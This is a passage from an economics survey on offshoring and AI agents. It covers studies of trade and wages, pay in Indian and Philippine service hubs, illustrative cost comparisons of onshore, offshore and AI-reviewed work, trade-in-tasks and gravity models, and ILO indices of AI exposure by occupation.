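In *Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers*, Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues (2014) linked data on trade and offshoring to individual workers in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, for 1984 to 2002. They found that globalisation had no significant effect on wages when measured by the worker's industry, but a clear effect when measured by occupation. A likely reason is that a bookkeeper who loses her job at a steel mill looks for work at a hospital, where she competes with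 the bookkeepers already there. The pressure on pay then spreads through the occupation and hardly shows up in a comparison between steel and healthcare.

Workers whom trade pushed into a different occupation lost 12 to 17 percentage points of real wages. Those estimates cover goods as well as services, and the occupation effects come partly from people leaving well-paid factory jobs. In a follow-up, *Why are American Workers getting Poorer?* (2015), Ebenstein, Harrison and McMillan found that offshoring to China had also lowered American wages, but that trade had mattered much more. Growing computer use and the replacement of labour by capital already explained more of the differences in employment between occupations than offshoring did.

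Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A sorted tale of globalization*, come closest to measuring what happened to the people Blinder was worried about. They took official data on services that American firms buy from and sell to other countries, matched the types of service to occupations, and followed white-collar workers from one March to the next in the Current Population Survey between 1996 and 2007. They call a switch "down" if the new occupation pays less on average than the old one. They estimate that ten years of rising service imports from China and India changed workers' chances as follows:

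| Outcome | Without the rise in imports | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched down to a lower-paying occupation | 21% | 28% |
| Switched up to a higher-paying occupation | 17% | 23% |
| White-collar unemployment rate | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The unemployment estimate is imprecise and could be zero. It is also sensitive to method: *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (Liu and Trefler 2017), an earlier draft, put the new rate at 3.9%. The average white-collar worker's earnings fell by only 1%, but earnings fell by 15% for workers who switched down and by 47% for those who became unemployed. American service exports partly offset the effects on switching and unemployment.

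Almost as many additional workers moved up as moved down, so the average barely changed. An employer who sends routine accounts work to India may need more people to manage the supplier or analyse the results, and some of the old accounts staff can take those jobs. The IZA survey describes the same pattern in 58 American manufacturing industries from 2000 to 2007. Offshoring mainly took jobs of medium complexity, and American-born workers shifted towards tasks that needed more communication and reasoning, without their overall employment falling.

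Liu and Trefler summarise similar findings from Britain. Offshoring raised skilled workers' wages and lowered unskilled workers' wages. In occupations that require a licence, service imports were associated with higher pay and more jobs, probably because a foreign supplier can do a solicitor's research but not the work that requires a licence.

### Growth in India and the Philippines

The effects of offshoring are hard to find in American statistics but obvious in the hubs. Infosys, an Indian software company founded in 1981, had more than 72,000 employees by 2007, and its rival Wipro had 66,000. The Philippine industry added an average of about 67,000 jobs a year between 1997 and 2025. Not all of these jobs replaced an American one, because when labour costs a fifth as much, a client can pay for work it would otherwise have skipped, such as chasing small unpaid bills.

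Fast hiring made it hard to keep staff. At 2003 turnover rates, an Indian call centre with 1,000 employees had to recruit and train about 420 people a year to stay the same size. Employers raised pay and opened offices in smaller cities, such as Jaipur and Coimbatore in India or Iloilo and Bacolod in the Philippines, where wages were lower and fewer rivals were hiring.

Many clients also opened captive centres, which are offshore offices they run with their own employees. The client avoids paying a supplier's profit margin, and the chance of a career inside a well-known multinational can help to keep staff. Captive centres also change the risk workers face from AI, because a client can let a supplier's contract lapse but has to dismiss its own employees to shrink an office in Bangalore.

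Pay in the hubs rose, but the gap with American pay narrowed slowly, mainly because it started so wide. In 2000 a beginning claims adjuster earned $1,500 a month in the US and about $300 in India. If Indian pay had then risen by 10% a year in dollars and American pay by 3%, the Indian adjuster would still have earned only 39% of the American salary after ten years, and catching up would have taken more than 24 years. The dollar saving on each job would have grown for the first seven years, because 3% of $1,500 is more than 10% of $300.

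The weakening rupee also slowed the convergence. It fell from about 45 to the dollar in 2000 to about 85 in early 2025, so a rupee salary had to rise by nearly 90% before it cost an American client more in dollars. High turnover may also have helped hold down average pay, since new recruits on starting salaries kept replacing people who had earned a few raises.

### Why equal work still earns unequal pay

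If offshoring had created one world market for office work, pay for the same work should have become similar everywhere. Online platforms are the best place to test this, because workers in many countries compete there for the same jobs and quote their prices in dollars. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023), the newer version of the platform study, uses the profiles of 100,023 freelancers in 183 countries. Over 60% of the freelancers were in India, the United States, the Philippines, Pakistan and Ukraine, and more than half of the employers were American.

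Indian freelancers earned about a third of what Americans did. Across countries, pay rose with GDP per head with an elasticity of 0.22, after adjusting for occupation, experience, test scores and client ratings. So a freelancer in a country with a tenth of American GDP per head earned about 40% less than a similar American. That gap is much smaller than the gap in ordinary local wages, but still large. Freelancers in richer American states also earned more than those in poorer ones, and a weaker version of the gap appeared among freelancers who worked for the same employer. The employer's country made almost no difference to pay.

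There are two plausible explanations. Freelancers in richer countries may be more productive in ways that tests and ratings miss, or they may simply ask for more because they could earn more locally. Brinatti and colleagues set out the second explanation in a model, where the online wage depends on the local wage:

log online wage = [θ ÷ (ρ + θ)] × log local wage + other terms

Here θ measures how readily workers switch between local and online work when pay changes, and ρ measures how readily clients switch between workers in different countries. If clients saw Indian and American programmers as interchangeable, ρ would be infinite, the fraction would be zero, and any remaining pay gap would reflect skill. An estimate of about 0.2 means that ρ is around four times θ, so clients do switch between countries, but not freely enough to erase the gap.

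Brinatti and colleagues use exchange rates to separate the effect of local labour markets from that of skill differences. If the rupee loses 10% against the dollar, Indian programmers are no less skilled, but their local job offers are worth less in dollars. Across 88,399 changes in individual freelancers' pay between 2012 and 2020, about 20% of a currency movement is passed on to dollar pay. So when the rupee loses 10%, an Indian freelancer's dollar rate falls by about 2% and their pay in rupees rises by about 8%. The 20% is close to the 0.22 from the comparison between countries, which suggests that local labour markets account for much of the gap. The test still can't rule out skill differences as part of the explanation for pay levels.

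Freelancers' rates also follow their competitors' rates, with an elasticity of 0.74. Indian freelancers did about a fifth of the jobs, so a 10% fall in their rates would lower American freelancers' rates by roughly 1.5%. A change that affects one offshoring hub therefore also affects workers in rich countries, at least in the markets where they compete directly. Most Americans in offshorable jobs are employees, and firms change employees' pay much less often, so the effect on them is probably slower and weaker.

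### Measuring offshorability from contracts

Because the platform records where both sides of each contract are, Brinatti and colleagues could replace the raters' judgment with a count. For each occupation, they divided what American employers paid to workers abroad by everything they paid for that work. All these jobs are remote, so Blinder's method would rate most of them as easy to move. The shares varied enormously:

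| Most offshored | Share sent abroad | Least offshored | Share sent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 93% | Corporate law | 24% |
| Business software specialists | 92% | Contract law | 29% |
| Medical translation | 88% | Grant writing | 29% |
| Legal translation | 87% | Intellectual property law | 33% |
| Mobile app development | 86% | CVs and cover letters | 33% |

Most of the jobs that stay require knowing how American institutions work. A grant writer has to know what an American foundation wants to read, and clients seem to doubt that someone abroad will. Broad occupation codes also hide this difference. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brinatti and colleagues counted jobs rather than payments and found that American employers sent 96% of international law jobs abroad but only 6% of tax law jobs, although both are in the same "legal" category.

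Pay also differed less between countries in the occupations that clients offshored more. This is consistent with competition evening out wages, but the correlation is weak and causation could be reversed.

The measure is biased because it covers only work that clients were willing to give to strangers, in small pieces, on a global freelance site. A hospital's billing or a bank's core software never appears there, though offices in Manila and Bangalore mostly do work of this kind. The contract shares are therefore better evidence of what keeps remote work in its home country than of how much of the whole economy will move offshore.

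### When robots competed with poorer exporters

Offshoring moved work to poorer countries, and automation in rich countries could bring some of it back. Industrial robots are the main precedent. *Robots and AI* (Ing and Grossman, 2023) reports that the average price of an industrial robot fell from $68,659 in 2005 to $27,074 in 2017, and the number in use worldwide grew from 1 million in 2009 to about 2.7 million in 2019. Car and electronics makers bought about 59% of the new robots in 2019, and both industries rely heavily on assembly in lower-wage countries.

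Cheaper robots can increase or reduce trade. A car company that installs robots in Ohio to make parts may stop buying those parts from Mexico. But if the robots make its cars cheaper, it may sell more of them and need more parts that robots can't yet make, including some from Mexico.

Researchers have found that robots in rich countries can either reduce or increase imports from poorer ones. Marius Faber compared local labour markets in Mexico and found that employment and exports suffered where local factories competed most directly with American robots. Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler also found that American robots slowed Mexico's exports to the United States, but they found no overall loss of jobs. Factory work declined in areas with many automatable jobs and grew elsewhere. In a study of many countries, Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich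 countries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries.

Faber's result supports the offshore-first forecast, and the last result supports the more-offshoring one. The Mexican studies suggest that the outcome depends on whether a region does the tasks that the machines can do or related tasks that they can't. That is worrying for a city that mainly answers phones, but less so for one that also does engineering design. Robots also spread more slowly than AI agents, because a factory has to buy and install each one, and they do a narrower range of tasks.

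### Correcting a forecast made from ratings

In 2007, a forecaster using only Blinder's scores would have expected the wrong American occupations to shrink. Some of these errors are easy to correct for, and the same corrections apply to forecasts based on AI exposure.

The simplest approach is to treat a rating as an upper limit on how much work could move, then look for evidence of how much has actually moved. Where contracts exist, as on the freelance platform, they can show differences between grant writing and technical support that a rating can't. For AI, the equivalent evidence is which tasks companies have handed over to it.

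Growth in demand needs its own estimate. If demand for an occupation's work grows by a fraction g, and a fraction s of that larger amount leaves for another country or for AI, then

jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = (1 + g) × (1 − s)

With 34% growth, an occupation can lose a quarter of its work without losing any jobs, as in the software example above. If AI agents take 60% of the work, demand has to grow by 150% to keep employment level. A rating gives some indication of how large s could become but doesn't measure g. Offshoring was slow enough for g to keep up in most American occupations. The same growth may not be enough if AI takes over the work in a few years.

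Net job numbers should also come with an estimate of what happens to the workers who move. Liu and Trefler found an average loss of 1% and a loss of 47% for the newly unemployed in the same episode, and a government planning unemployment insurance needs the second figure more.

Suppliers can also change their prices, which the ratings don't measure. If an AI agent does an hour's work for $4 and an Indian call centre charges $5.20, the call centre may cut its price before it loses the contract. How far it can cut depends on what its staff could earn elsewhere in India. A weaker rupee would help it compete but make imported goods more expensive for its workers. Competition from AI could therefore lower pay in the hubs before it reduces the number of jobs.

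Some of the reasons American jobs survived offshoring give no protection against AI. Ozimek thinks clients prefer American freelancers partly because of a shared language and culture. Language models write fluent American English, so the language part of that advantage is already weak, though the advantage of knowing a client's business from the inside may last longer.

His finding about working from home is more troubling for high-wage workers. Much of the work that could have gone to India stayed in the United States, and many of the people doing it now work from home. This weakens the offshore-first argument that the easily moved work has already left rich countries, though the legal and grant-writing contracts suggest that some of the work that stayed was never easy to move.

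## Models of when AI replaces onshore or offshore workers

A company can now give a task to a worker at home, a worker abroad, or an AI agent whose work a person checks. Economic models of AI and offshoring mostly compare the costs of these options and predict how wages and jobs change once many firms choose the cheapest.

### A worked cost comparison

The prices in this example are illustrative. An onshore worker costs the client $30 an hour. An offshore worker costs $8 an hour plus coordination, which adds $4 for well-specified work, such as entering claims, and $16 for work that needs a lot of context, such as answering an angry letter from a large customer. An AI agent costs $1 for the same amount of work, plus the cost of a reviewer's time. The review share, meaning the hours of review per hour of work, is 0.2 for the well-specified work and 0.5 for the work that needs context.

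| Cost of one hour's work (illustrative) | Well-specified | Needs context |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore worker | $30 | $30 |
| Offshore worker | $12 | $24 |
| AI with onshore reviewer | $7 | $16 |
| AI with offshore reviewer | $3.40 | $13 |

The AI rows use a simple formula:

cost = AI fee + review share × reviewer's hourly cost

For well-specified work, this gives $1 + 0.2 × $30 = $7 with an onshore reviewer and $1 + 0.2 × $12 = $3.40 with an offshore reviewer.

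The offshore prices are close to real ones. The Philippine contact-centre and BPO industry takes in about $20,000 a year per job, or roughly $10 an hour, and Indian freelancers earn about a third of what Americans do. A tax on payments to foreign suppliers would raise the offshore prices.

AI is the cheapest option in both columns, and most of its cost is the reviewer's pay, which is $15 in the $16 case. Halving the AI fee would save the client 50 cents, while halving the review share would save $7.50.

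### How one table supports three forecasts

The high-wage-first forecast follows from the saving on each hour. If a client gives well-specified work to AI with an offshore reviewer, it saves $26.60 by replacing an onshore worker and $8.60 by replacing an offshore one. A firm that can reorganise only a few processes a year would therefore start at home. The AI fee can also rise much further before the onshore worker becomes the cheaper option. If the reviewer costs as much per hour as the worker who did the job before, AI is cheaper whenever

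AI fee < (1 − review share) × worker's hourly cost

For well-specified work the limit is $24 onshore and $9.60 offshore. At any fee between those two, AI replaces only the onshore workers.

Adding the one-off cost of switching produces the offshore-first forecast. Before an agent can take over a process, someone must write down the rules, connect the software and test the results. Suppose this costs $2 per hour of work for a Manila claims desk that already runs on written instructions, and $20 for an American process that exists mostly in the heads of the people who do it. The saving on the Manila desk's well-specified work falls from $8.60 an hour to $6.60, while the $17 saving on the American work, which needs context, becomes a $3 loss. The firm therefore starts in Manila, even though wages there are much lower.

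The forecast that AI will increase offshoring also starts from American work that needs context. Before AI, moving this work abroad saved only $6 an hour, which hardly justified the trouble. Moving it to AI with an offshore reviewer saves $17 an hour, and every 100 hours that leave the United States create 50 hours of review work abroad. AI might also reduce the coordination cost. If that cost fell from $16 to $8 an hour, an ordinary offshore worker could do the job for $16 an hour, including coordination. So far the pattern has not appeared in programming, where Raymond and Dillon found no shift of hiring towards India after firms bought Copilot.

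Much of the disagreement comes down to where the reviewer sits. Suppose a client has 100 hours of well-specified work offshore and 100 hours of context-heavy work onshore, and gives all of it to AI:

| | Onshore hours | Offshore hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| All reviewers onshore | 70 | 0 |
| Reviewers where the work was before | 50 | 20 |
| All reviewers offshore | 0 | 70 |

If the client has all the reviewing done either onshore or offshore, workers in the other location lose all their work. Offshore hours can even rise. With 300 hours of context-heavy work onshore instead of 100, an offshore team that did all the reviewing would go from 100 hours of work to 170.

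Offshore reviewers cost less per hour, but those who don't know the client well may take longer. For well-specified work, an offshore reviewer is cheaper overall if they take less than 2.5 times as long as an onshore one ($30 ÷ $12). For context-heavy work the limit is only 1.25 times ($30 ÷ $24), so a fairly small difference in speed can make onshore review cheaper. Privacy rules and licences also favour onshore review. The most likely result is therefore close to the third row of the table, where the offshore team loses 80% of its hours and the onshore team loses half.

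### How much the work has to grow

The table assumes that the client wants the same amount of work as before. Cheaper work may lead it to want more. As with offshoring, a team's hours change by a factor of (1 + g) × (1 − s), where g is the growth in the work and s is the fraction that leaves. When AI takes over, only the review share r stays with people, so their hours hold up only if

(1 + g) × r ≥ 1, or 1 + g ≥ 1 ÷ r

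At a review share of 0.2, the quantity of work has to reach five times its old level. At 0.5 it has to double.

Raymond and Dillon use a slightly fuller version of this condition for programmers:

L = m × T ÷ a

L is the labour a firm needs from one group of workers, T is its total volume of software work, m is the group's share of that work, and a is output per worker. If the group's share stays the same and AI multiplies output per worker by 1/r, the volume has to grow by the same factor for the group to keep its hours. The share matters for offshoring because a group can also keep its hours by taking over another group's work, as the offshore reviewers do in the last row of the table. Raymond and Dillon could observe hiring but not m, T or a, so their results show only the net effect.

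A lower price alone will often not raise volume enough to meet the condition. When the reviewer earns as much per hour as the worker AI replaced, the AI fee is added to the reviewer's pay, so the cost of the work always falls by less than a factor of 1/r. In the well-specified offshore case, the cost falls from $12 to $3.40, a factor of about 3.5, but volume has to grow fivefold. Each 1% fall in price would therefore have to raise volume by about 1.3%.

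Software may pass that test, since firms want many programs they can't afford. Claims processing probably won't, because the number of claims depends on how often people fall ill, and an insurer has no use for five times as many records. Telephone support is somewhere in between, because some companies that now hide their phone number might answer calls if doing so were cheap.

The review share can also fall without any improvement in the AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI automation, considers jobs made up of consecutive steps. If an agent does all the steps, a person can check the final result instead of every step. If four steps used to take ten minutes each, checking each one for two minutes gives a review share of 0.2, while checking only the last output for four minutes gives 0.1. But errors accumulate across steps. If each step is right 95% of the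 time, all four are right only about 81% of the time.

This also means that an agent may take over a step that a person does better. If the AI is good at one step and poor at the next, handing the next step to a person requires an extra check, which can cost more than the person's skill is worth. AI's savings may come from removing the clean handovers that made office work easy to offshore, because removing a handover also removes a check.

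### What AI work costs now

The best figures for computer work are a year old. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $0.94 (about 4% as much) and one built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39 (about 10%). At the same ratios, AI fees for work that costs $30 an hour would be $1.14 and $2.89, so the $1 in the example is realistic for the cheaper agent.

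Those prices don't include review. If a person paid the human rate reviewed the work, the more expensive agent would cost $7.35 per task with a review share of 0.2 and $14.79 with a share of 0.5. According to the study, the savings also depend on agents reaching the quality the client wants, so part of the 90% saving reflects worse work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a measure that avoids this problem: the least spending an agent needs to reach a fixed score. An agent that never reaches the score has no finite price on this measure, however little it costs to use.

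The AI fee may be much higher for long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that the well-known graphs of how long a task AI can complete omit the cost, and finds some evidence that agents' hourly cost has risen with task length. Others dispute this. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes METR's attempt to find the point where people become cheaper, which METR calls the "expenditure horizon". METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. Agents tend to beat people on small budgets but fall behind as the budget grows and the remaining improvements get harder.

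In the example, the hourly limits for work that needs context are $15 onshore and $12 offshore. If an agent's fee on long, difficult jobs were $14 an hour, it would replace the onshore worker but not the offshore one.

Customer support could end up in a similar position. Gartner (2026), a business consultancy, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per customer problem resolved, which is more than many offshore agents cost per problem. If a human agent resolves five problems an hour, AI at $3 per problem would cost $15 to do the same work. That is more than the $12 offshore price but half the $30 onshore price, so a client would replace its American agents and keep its Filipino ones. If the problems are harder and an agent resolves only three an hour, AI would cost $9, less than either agent.

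Gartner bases its prediction on rising data-centre costs, AI vendors' need to start making profits, and the extra computation that complicated cases need. The prediction could easily be wrong, since the price of a given level of AI performance has kept falling, and Gartner gives no calculation in its announcement. But Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists expenses beyond the AI fee, such as software that connects the model to the company's records and controls on what it may do. A large client can spread these over millions of calls, while a small one may find a Manila call centre cheaper for years.

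### Trade in tasks

The cost table holds wages fixed, but wages change when many firms make the same choice. In *Trading Tasks*, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) modeled how offshoring affects wages in the country that sends the work away.

They treat production as a long list of small tasks and rank the tasks of low-skilled workers by how hard they are to do from abroad. Task i takes βt(i) hours of foreign labour for each hour it would take at home. The function t(i) rises along the list, and β stands for the general difficulty of working at a distance, which falls when phone lines or software improve. With a home wage of w and a foreign wage of w\*, firms send tasks abroad up to a last task, I, where the two costs are equal:

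w = βt(I)w\*

At wages of $30 an hour at home and $8 abroad, firms would offshore every task that takes fewer than 3.75 foreign hours per home hour. In the worked example, well-specified work takes 1.5 foreign hours per home hour and work that needs context takes 3, so firms would offshore both. The model leaves out the one-off cost of moving a process, which is one reason firms keep work at home when the saving is small.

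If β falls a little, firms move a few more tasks abroad, but they save little on these because each cost almost the same in either place. They save more on the tasks that were already abroad, which all become cheaper. Firms that use a lot of low-skilled labour save the most, so they expand and hire more low-skilled workers at home. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect, because it works as if the home workers had become more productive.

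Two other effects can pull wages down. The workers whose tasks went abroad need new jobs and compete with others for them, which is the labour-supply effect. In a large country, the goods that use a lot of low-skilled labour also become cheaper, which usually lowers the pay of the people who make them. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg add the three effects together:

ŵ = −Ω̂ + μ₁p̂ − μ₂ × dI ÷ (1 − I)

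A hat means a percentage change. Ω is the average cost of the low-skilled tasks relative to doing them all at home, p is the price of the labour-intensive good, and I is the fraction of tasks done abroad. The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ depend on the economy.

In a small country that makes two products with two kinds of workers, only the productivity effect remains, and low-skilled wages rise. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg present this case as a teaching device. A country that makes only one product is a better guide to what can go wrong. There, the first tasks to leave always lower the wages of low-skilled workers, because no tasks are yet abroad for the firm to save on. Further offshoring raises their wages only if

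σγη > 1 − θ

θ is the low-skilled workers' share of costs, σ is how easily firms can substitute between low-skilled and high-skilled tasks, η is how steeply the difficulty of offshoring rises along the list, and γ goes from 0 to 1 as firms offshore more tasks. If σ and η are both 1 and low-skilled workers account for 70% of costs, wages start to recover after firms have offshored about 35% of the tasks. If low-skilled workers account for 40% of costs, wages keep falling until firms have offshored about 78%.

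The same logic applies to high-skilled work. In the small-country case, making engineers' tasks easier to offshore raises engineers' wages and does not change low-skilled wages.

In this model, an AI agent is another place to send tasks, and its fee and the time spent reviewing its work replace the foreign wage. Automating the first tasks hurts the workers who did them, while later price cuts on automated tasks help those who remain. Replacing the Manila claims desk with AI would hurt the clerks there but could raise demand for the insurer's American staff, because the insurer would save money on work that had already moved offshore.

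The gain depends on the firm keeping the saving. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg illustrate this by comparing offshoring with immigration. When moving to a rich country becomes easier, firms still pay immigrants the local wage, so the immigrants receive the gain and the firms have no reason to expand. An AI supplier with enough bargaining power could also capture the gain. In *Burning the Bridge*, the supplier's bargaining share determines where the price of an agent falls between the supplier's own cost and the cost of the human alternative. With a share of one half and a cost of $1, the supplier would charge $15.50 to replace a $30 onshore worker and $6.50 to replace a $12 offshore one. The client would still save more by replacing the onshore worker, but the difference would be $9, rather than the $18 it would be if the supplier charged only its cost.

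The model also assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another. Kohler and Wrona (2010), in *Offshoring Tasks, yet Creating Jobs?*, drop that assumption and allow for unemployment while people search for work. In their model, cheaper offshoring destroys jobs when tasks move abroad and creates jobs when the savings lead firms to expand. As offshoring becomes easier, employment can fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, so the early change is a poor guide to the final result.

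Finally, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg treat each task as separable from the rest, a weakness they acknowledge. A nurse, for example, is most useful when the surgeon is in the same room. Office tasks also depend on each other, though less so, and the theory of chained steps suggests that AI makes this dependence more important, because what an agent does with one task depends on who does the tasks before and after it.

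### Counting offshore workers from trade figures

Richard Baldwin and Jonathan Dingel, two trade economists, asked how many more jobs would go abroad if distance mattered less. Baldwin and Dingel (2021), in *Telemigration and development*, start from the fact that a person who works for a foreign client is exporting a service. They can therefore estimate the number of such workers without surveying anyone:

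offshore workers = value of services imported ÷ average foreign wage

In 2019 the United States imported about $11 billion of "other business services" from India. This category includes much office work. Baldwin and Dingel put Indian pay at about $4,500 a year, so these imports amounted to 2.38 million jobs. Imports from Canada were about as large but amounted to only 190,000 jobs, because Canadian workers earned about $60,000.

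Baldwin and Dingel acknowledge that this method is rough. Clients also pay for offices, equipment and the supplier's profit, so dividing by wages alone gives too many workers. Philippine contact centres report $20,000 of revenue per job, and at that rate $11 billion would support about 550,000 jobs. On the other hand, trade statistics record computer services separately, and software is the largest part of what India sells.

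Baldwin and Dingel predict growth with a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining how much two countries trade. Trade rises with the size of both economies and falls with the distance between them and with barriers such as different languages or legal systems. They estimate that 1% less distance goes with about 0.7% more trade in these services. If the distance between India and the United States were cut by a quarter, which would put Bangalore roughly where Taipei is, American imports of these services from India would rise by about 18%, and India would gain 420,000 jobs in a workforce of around half a billion. (Compounding the percentages properly gives about 23% and 540,000 jobs.)

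The effect is modest partly because the trade was small to begin with, and partly because standard gravity models assume a constant elasticity. A 1% cut in trade costs therefore always raises trade by the same percentage. This amounts to assuming that countries' cost advantages vary smoothly from one task to the next, so each small improvement makes only a few more tasks worth moving and there is no tipping point.

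Growth can still be fast for other reasons. India's exports of these services grew 12% a year between 2005 and 2019, or nearly fivefold in total, while the measured effect of distance hardly changed. Much of that growth presumably came from India's supply of trained workers and experienced firms, which a calculation about distance holds fixed.

Baldwin and Dingel then show how a small change could have a large effect. They consider a case where rich countries are far ahead in a few sophisticated services, such as high finance, and have a smaller, roughly equal lead in all the rest. They argue that this pattern is plausible because ordinary services change slowly, which gives poorer countries time to learn them. On a graph, the rich countries' advantage looks like a hockey stick, with a long flat handle for ordinary services and a short blade for sophisticated ones.

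On the handle, almost all tasks have the same cost gap. Suppose each costs $30 in the rich country and $20 in the poor one. If working at a distance adds 60%, the imported service costs $32 and no tasks move. If it adds only 45%, the price drops to $29 and every task on the handle becomes worth moving at the same time. In the full model, wages in the two countries would adjust and stop some of this, but slowly, because trade in goods largely sets those wages. Rich countries would gain few exports in return, since they already sell the services on the blade.

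Nobody has tested whether the hockey stick is real. If it is, the forecast of more offshoring becomes much stronger, because AI could lower the costs that keep these tasks onshore. Baldwin and Dingel show that jobs people can do remotely depend more than other jobs on good English, persuasion and reading other people's reactions. AI can probably remove the language barrier more easily than the other two.

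The same shape would also make hubs more vulnerable. If a large block of offshore work costs clients about $12 an hour, AI whose price includes review would replace almost none of it at $13 but could replace most of it at $11. A forecaster who saw little change as the price fell from $20 to $13 would have no warning of the replacement that could follow at $11.

### Two regions and one level of AI

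The cost table has workers and reviewers, but none of the models so far includes the people who handle difficult cases. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at the Spanish business school IESE, built a model around them. In it, people differ in how much they know. Those who do routine work face problems of varying difficulty, solve the ones they know how to solve, and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Helping takes up solvers' time, so it is more efficient to keep them away from routine work.

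Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, model a rich region and a poor one. Before AI, the rich region specialises in solving problems and the poor region in routine work, as when a call centre in the Philippines passes its hardest cases to engineers in the United States. AI then turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and the results depend on that level.

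Suppose a Filipino agent can solve 60% of cases, and an American solver can help with each of the rest in a quarter of the time a case normally takes. One solver can then support ten agents. Now suppose there are also 100 AI agents in the United States.

If the AI is basic, meaning it knows about as much as the Filipino agents, the 100 AI agents need ten solvers. The best American solvers switch to supporting AI, and firms need fewer routine workers abroad. The Filipino agents have to get help from someone else, so the most knowledgeable of them become solvers. The rich region exports less problem-solving. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, a plain-language summary, adds that if the change is large enough, the poor region could begin to export problem-solving.

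If the AI is sophisticated, meaning it knows about as much as the American solvers, it has the opposite effect. Ten AI agents working as solvers can support 100 more routine workers, and firms look for those workers in the poor region. The rich region then exports more problem-solving, which strengthens the old pattern of offshoring.

Basic AI therefore leads to something like the offshore-first forecast, and sophisticated AI leads to the more-offshoring forecast. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, work out who gains and who loses from each kind of AI in a single economy. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. The least knowledgeable lose from basic AI, which competes with them and draws the best solvers away, but gain from sophisticated AI, which gives them cheap expert help. Sophisticated AI also pushes the weakest human solvers back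 into routine work. In an offshoring company, many of these solvers would be mid-level staff in the rich country, so some high-wage workers lose out even while offshoring grows.

These results assume that AI agents can work on their own. If they can only advise people, the least knowledgeable gain the most, though total output is lower.

Ide and Talamàs place all the computing power in the rich region, where most of it is located. This assumption determines which region sells the AI's work, so it affects trade figures. It also limits what the poor region can do on its own. In the model, a ban on autonomous AI in the poor region does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable ones.

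The other main assumption is that an AI agent is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge. A human clerk who can't solve a problem usually realizes this and passes it on, and the model assumes AI agents do the same. A real AI agent may give a confident wrong answer, so somebody has to check the easy cases as well as the hard ones. That checking is the review share, and it takes up some of the human time that AI frees for other work in the model. Real AI agents also don't have a single level of knowledge. The same system can be better than an American engineer at finding a software fault and worse than a new Filipino call-center worker at noticing that a caller has given the wrong account number. A company that uses it may therefore see the effects of basic and sophisticated AI at the same time, in different departments.

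The model also assumes that people who lose one routine job can always find another production opportunity, so the volume condition never binds. This is why sophisticated AI can create so much work for the poor region in the model. But a company that receives a fixed number of calls has no use for 100 extra agents, however cheap the expert help is. The paper's numerical results come from simulations, and its replication code (2025) uses no outside data, so the results indicate which way trade would move under the model's assumptions but not by how much.

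*Burning the Bridge* looks at the same arrangement from the poorer country's side. In local services, more foreign agents reduce Brazil's output if the agents' supplier takes more than 15% of the saving. For exporters the limit is about 66%, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents. Outsourcing is an export industry, so a hub such as India may still be better off when its outsourcing firms buy American AI.

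That advantage shrinks if clients insist on sharing the saving, and they can see that the outsourcing firm's costs have dropped. When export prices fall, the country has to sell more to keep its income. Local skills may also fade. In the model, once a country's firms have let their staff go and lost their know-how, returning to human work costs more, and the foreign supplier can raise its price when the contract comes up for renewal.

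## Estimates of AI exposure by occupation and country

Comparing the cost of a worker with that of an AI agent assumes that the agent can attempt the task. Researchers use AI exposure scores to estimate which tasks it can attempt, and they build these scores much as Blinder built his ratings. They list the tasks in each job, rate them and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. They then use a country's job statistics to combine the occupation scores into a national figure.

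### From a task list to a national score

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, built its latest index of AI exposure with NASK, a Polish research institute. Poland's official list of occupations divides jobs into 29,753 tasks. According to *Generative AI and jobs* (2025), the team asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of these tasks and collected 52,558 answers. The team compared these answers with the views of a small group of international experts, who held several rounds of discussion, and adjusted the ratings. A model trained on the adjusted ratings then scored the remaining tasks.

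The ILO calculates both the average score of an occupation's tasks and how widely the scores vary. Suppose the ratings for five tasks in each of two jobs look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Task ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Branch supervisor | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

*Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) sorts exposed occupations into four "gradients" by how exposed their tasks are on average and how much that exposure varies from task to task. Suppose AI could do a good part of every task a clerk does, but could do three of a supervisor's tasks almost completely and hardly any of the other two. The supervisor would be more likely to keep the job and spend the time differently. In gradients 1 and 2, AI is more likely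 to help workers than to replace them. Gradients 3 and 4 carry a higher risk of automation, and the jobs in gradient 4 have the most consistently exposed tasks. The paper estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in an exposed occupation, but only 3.3% are in gradient 4.

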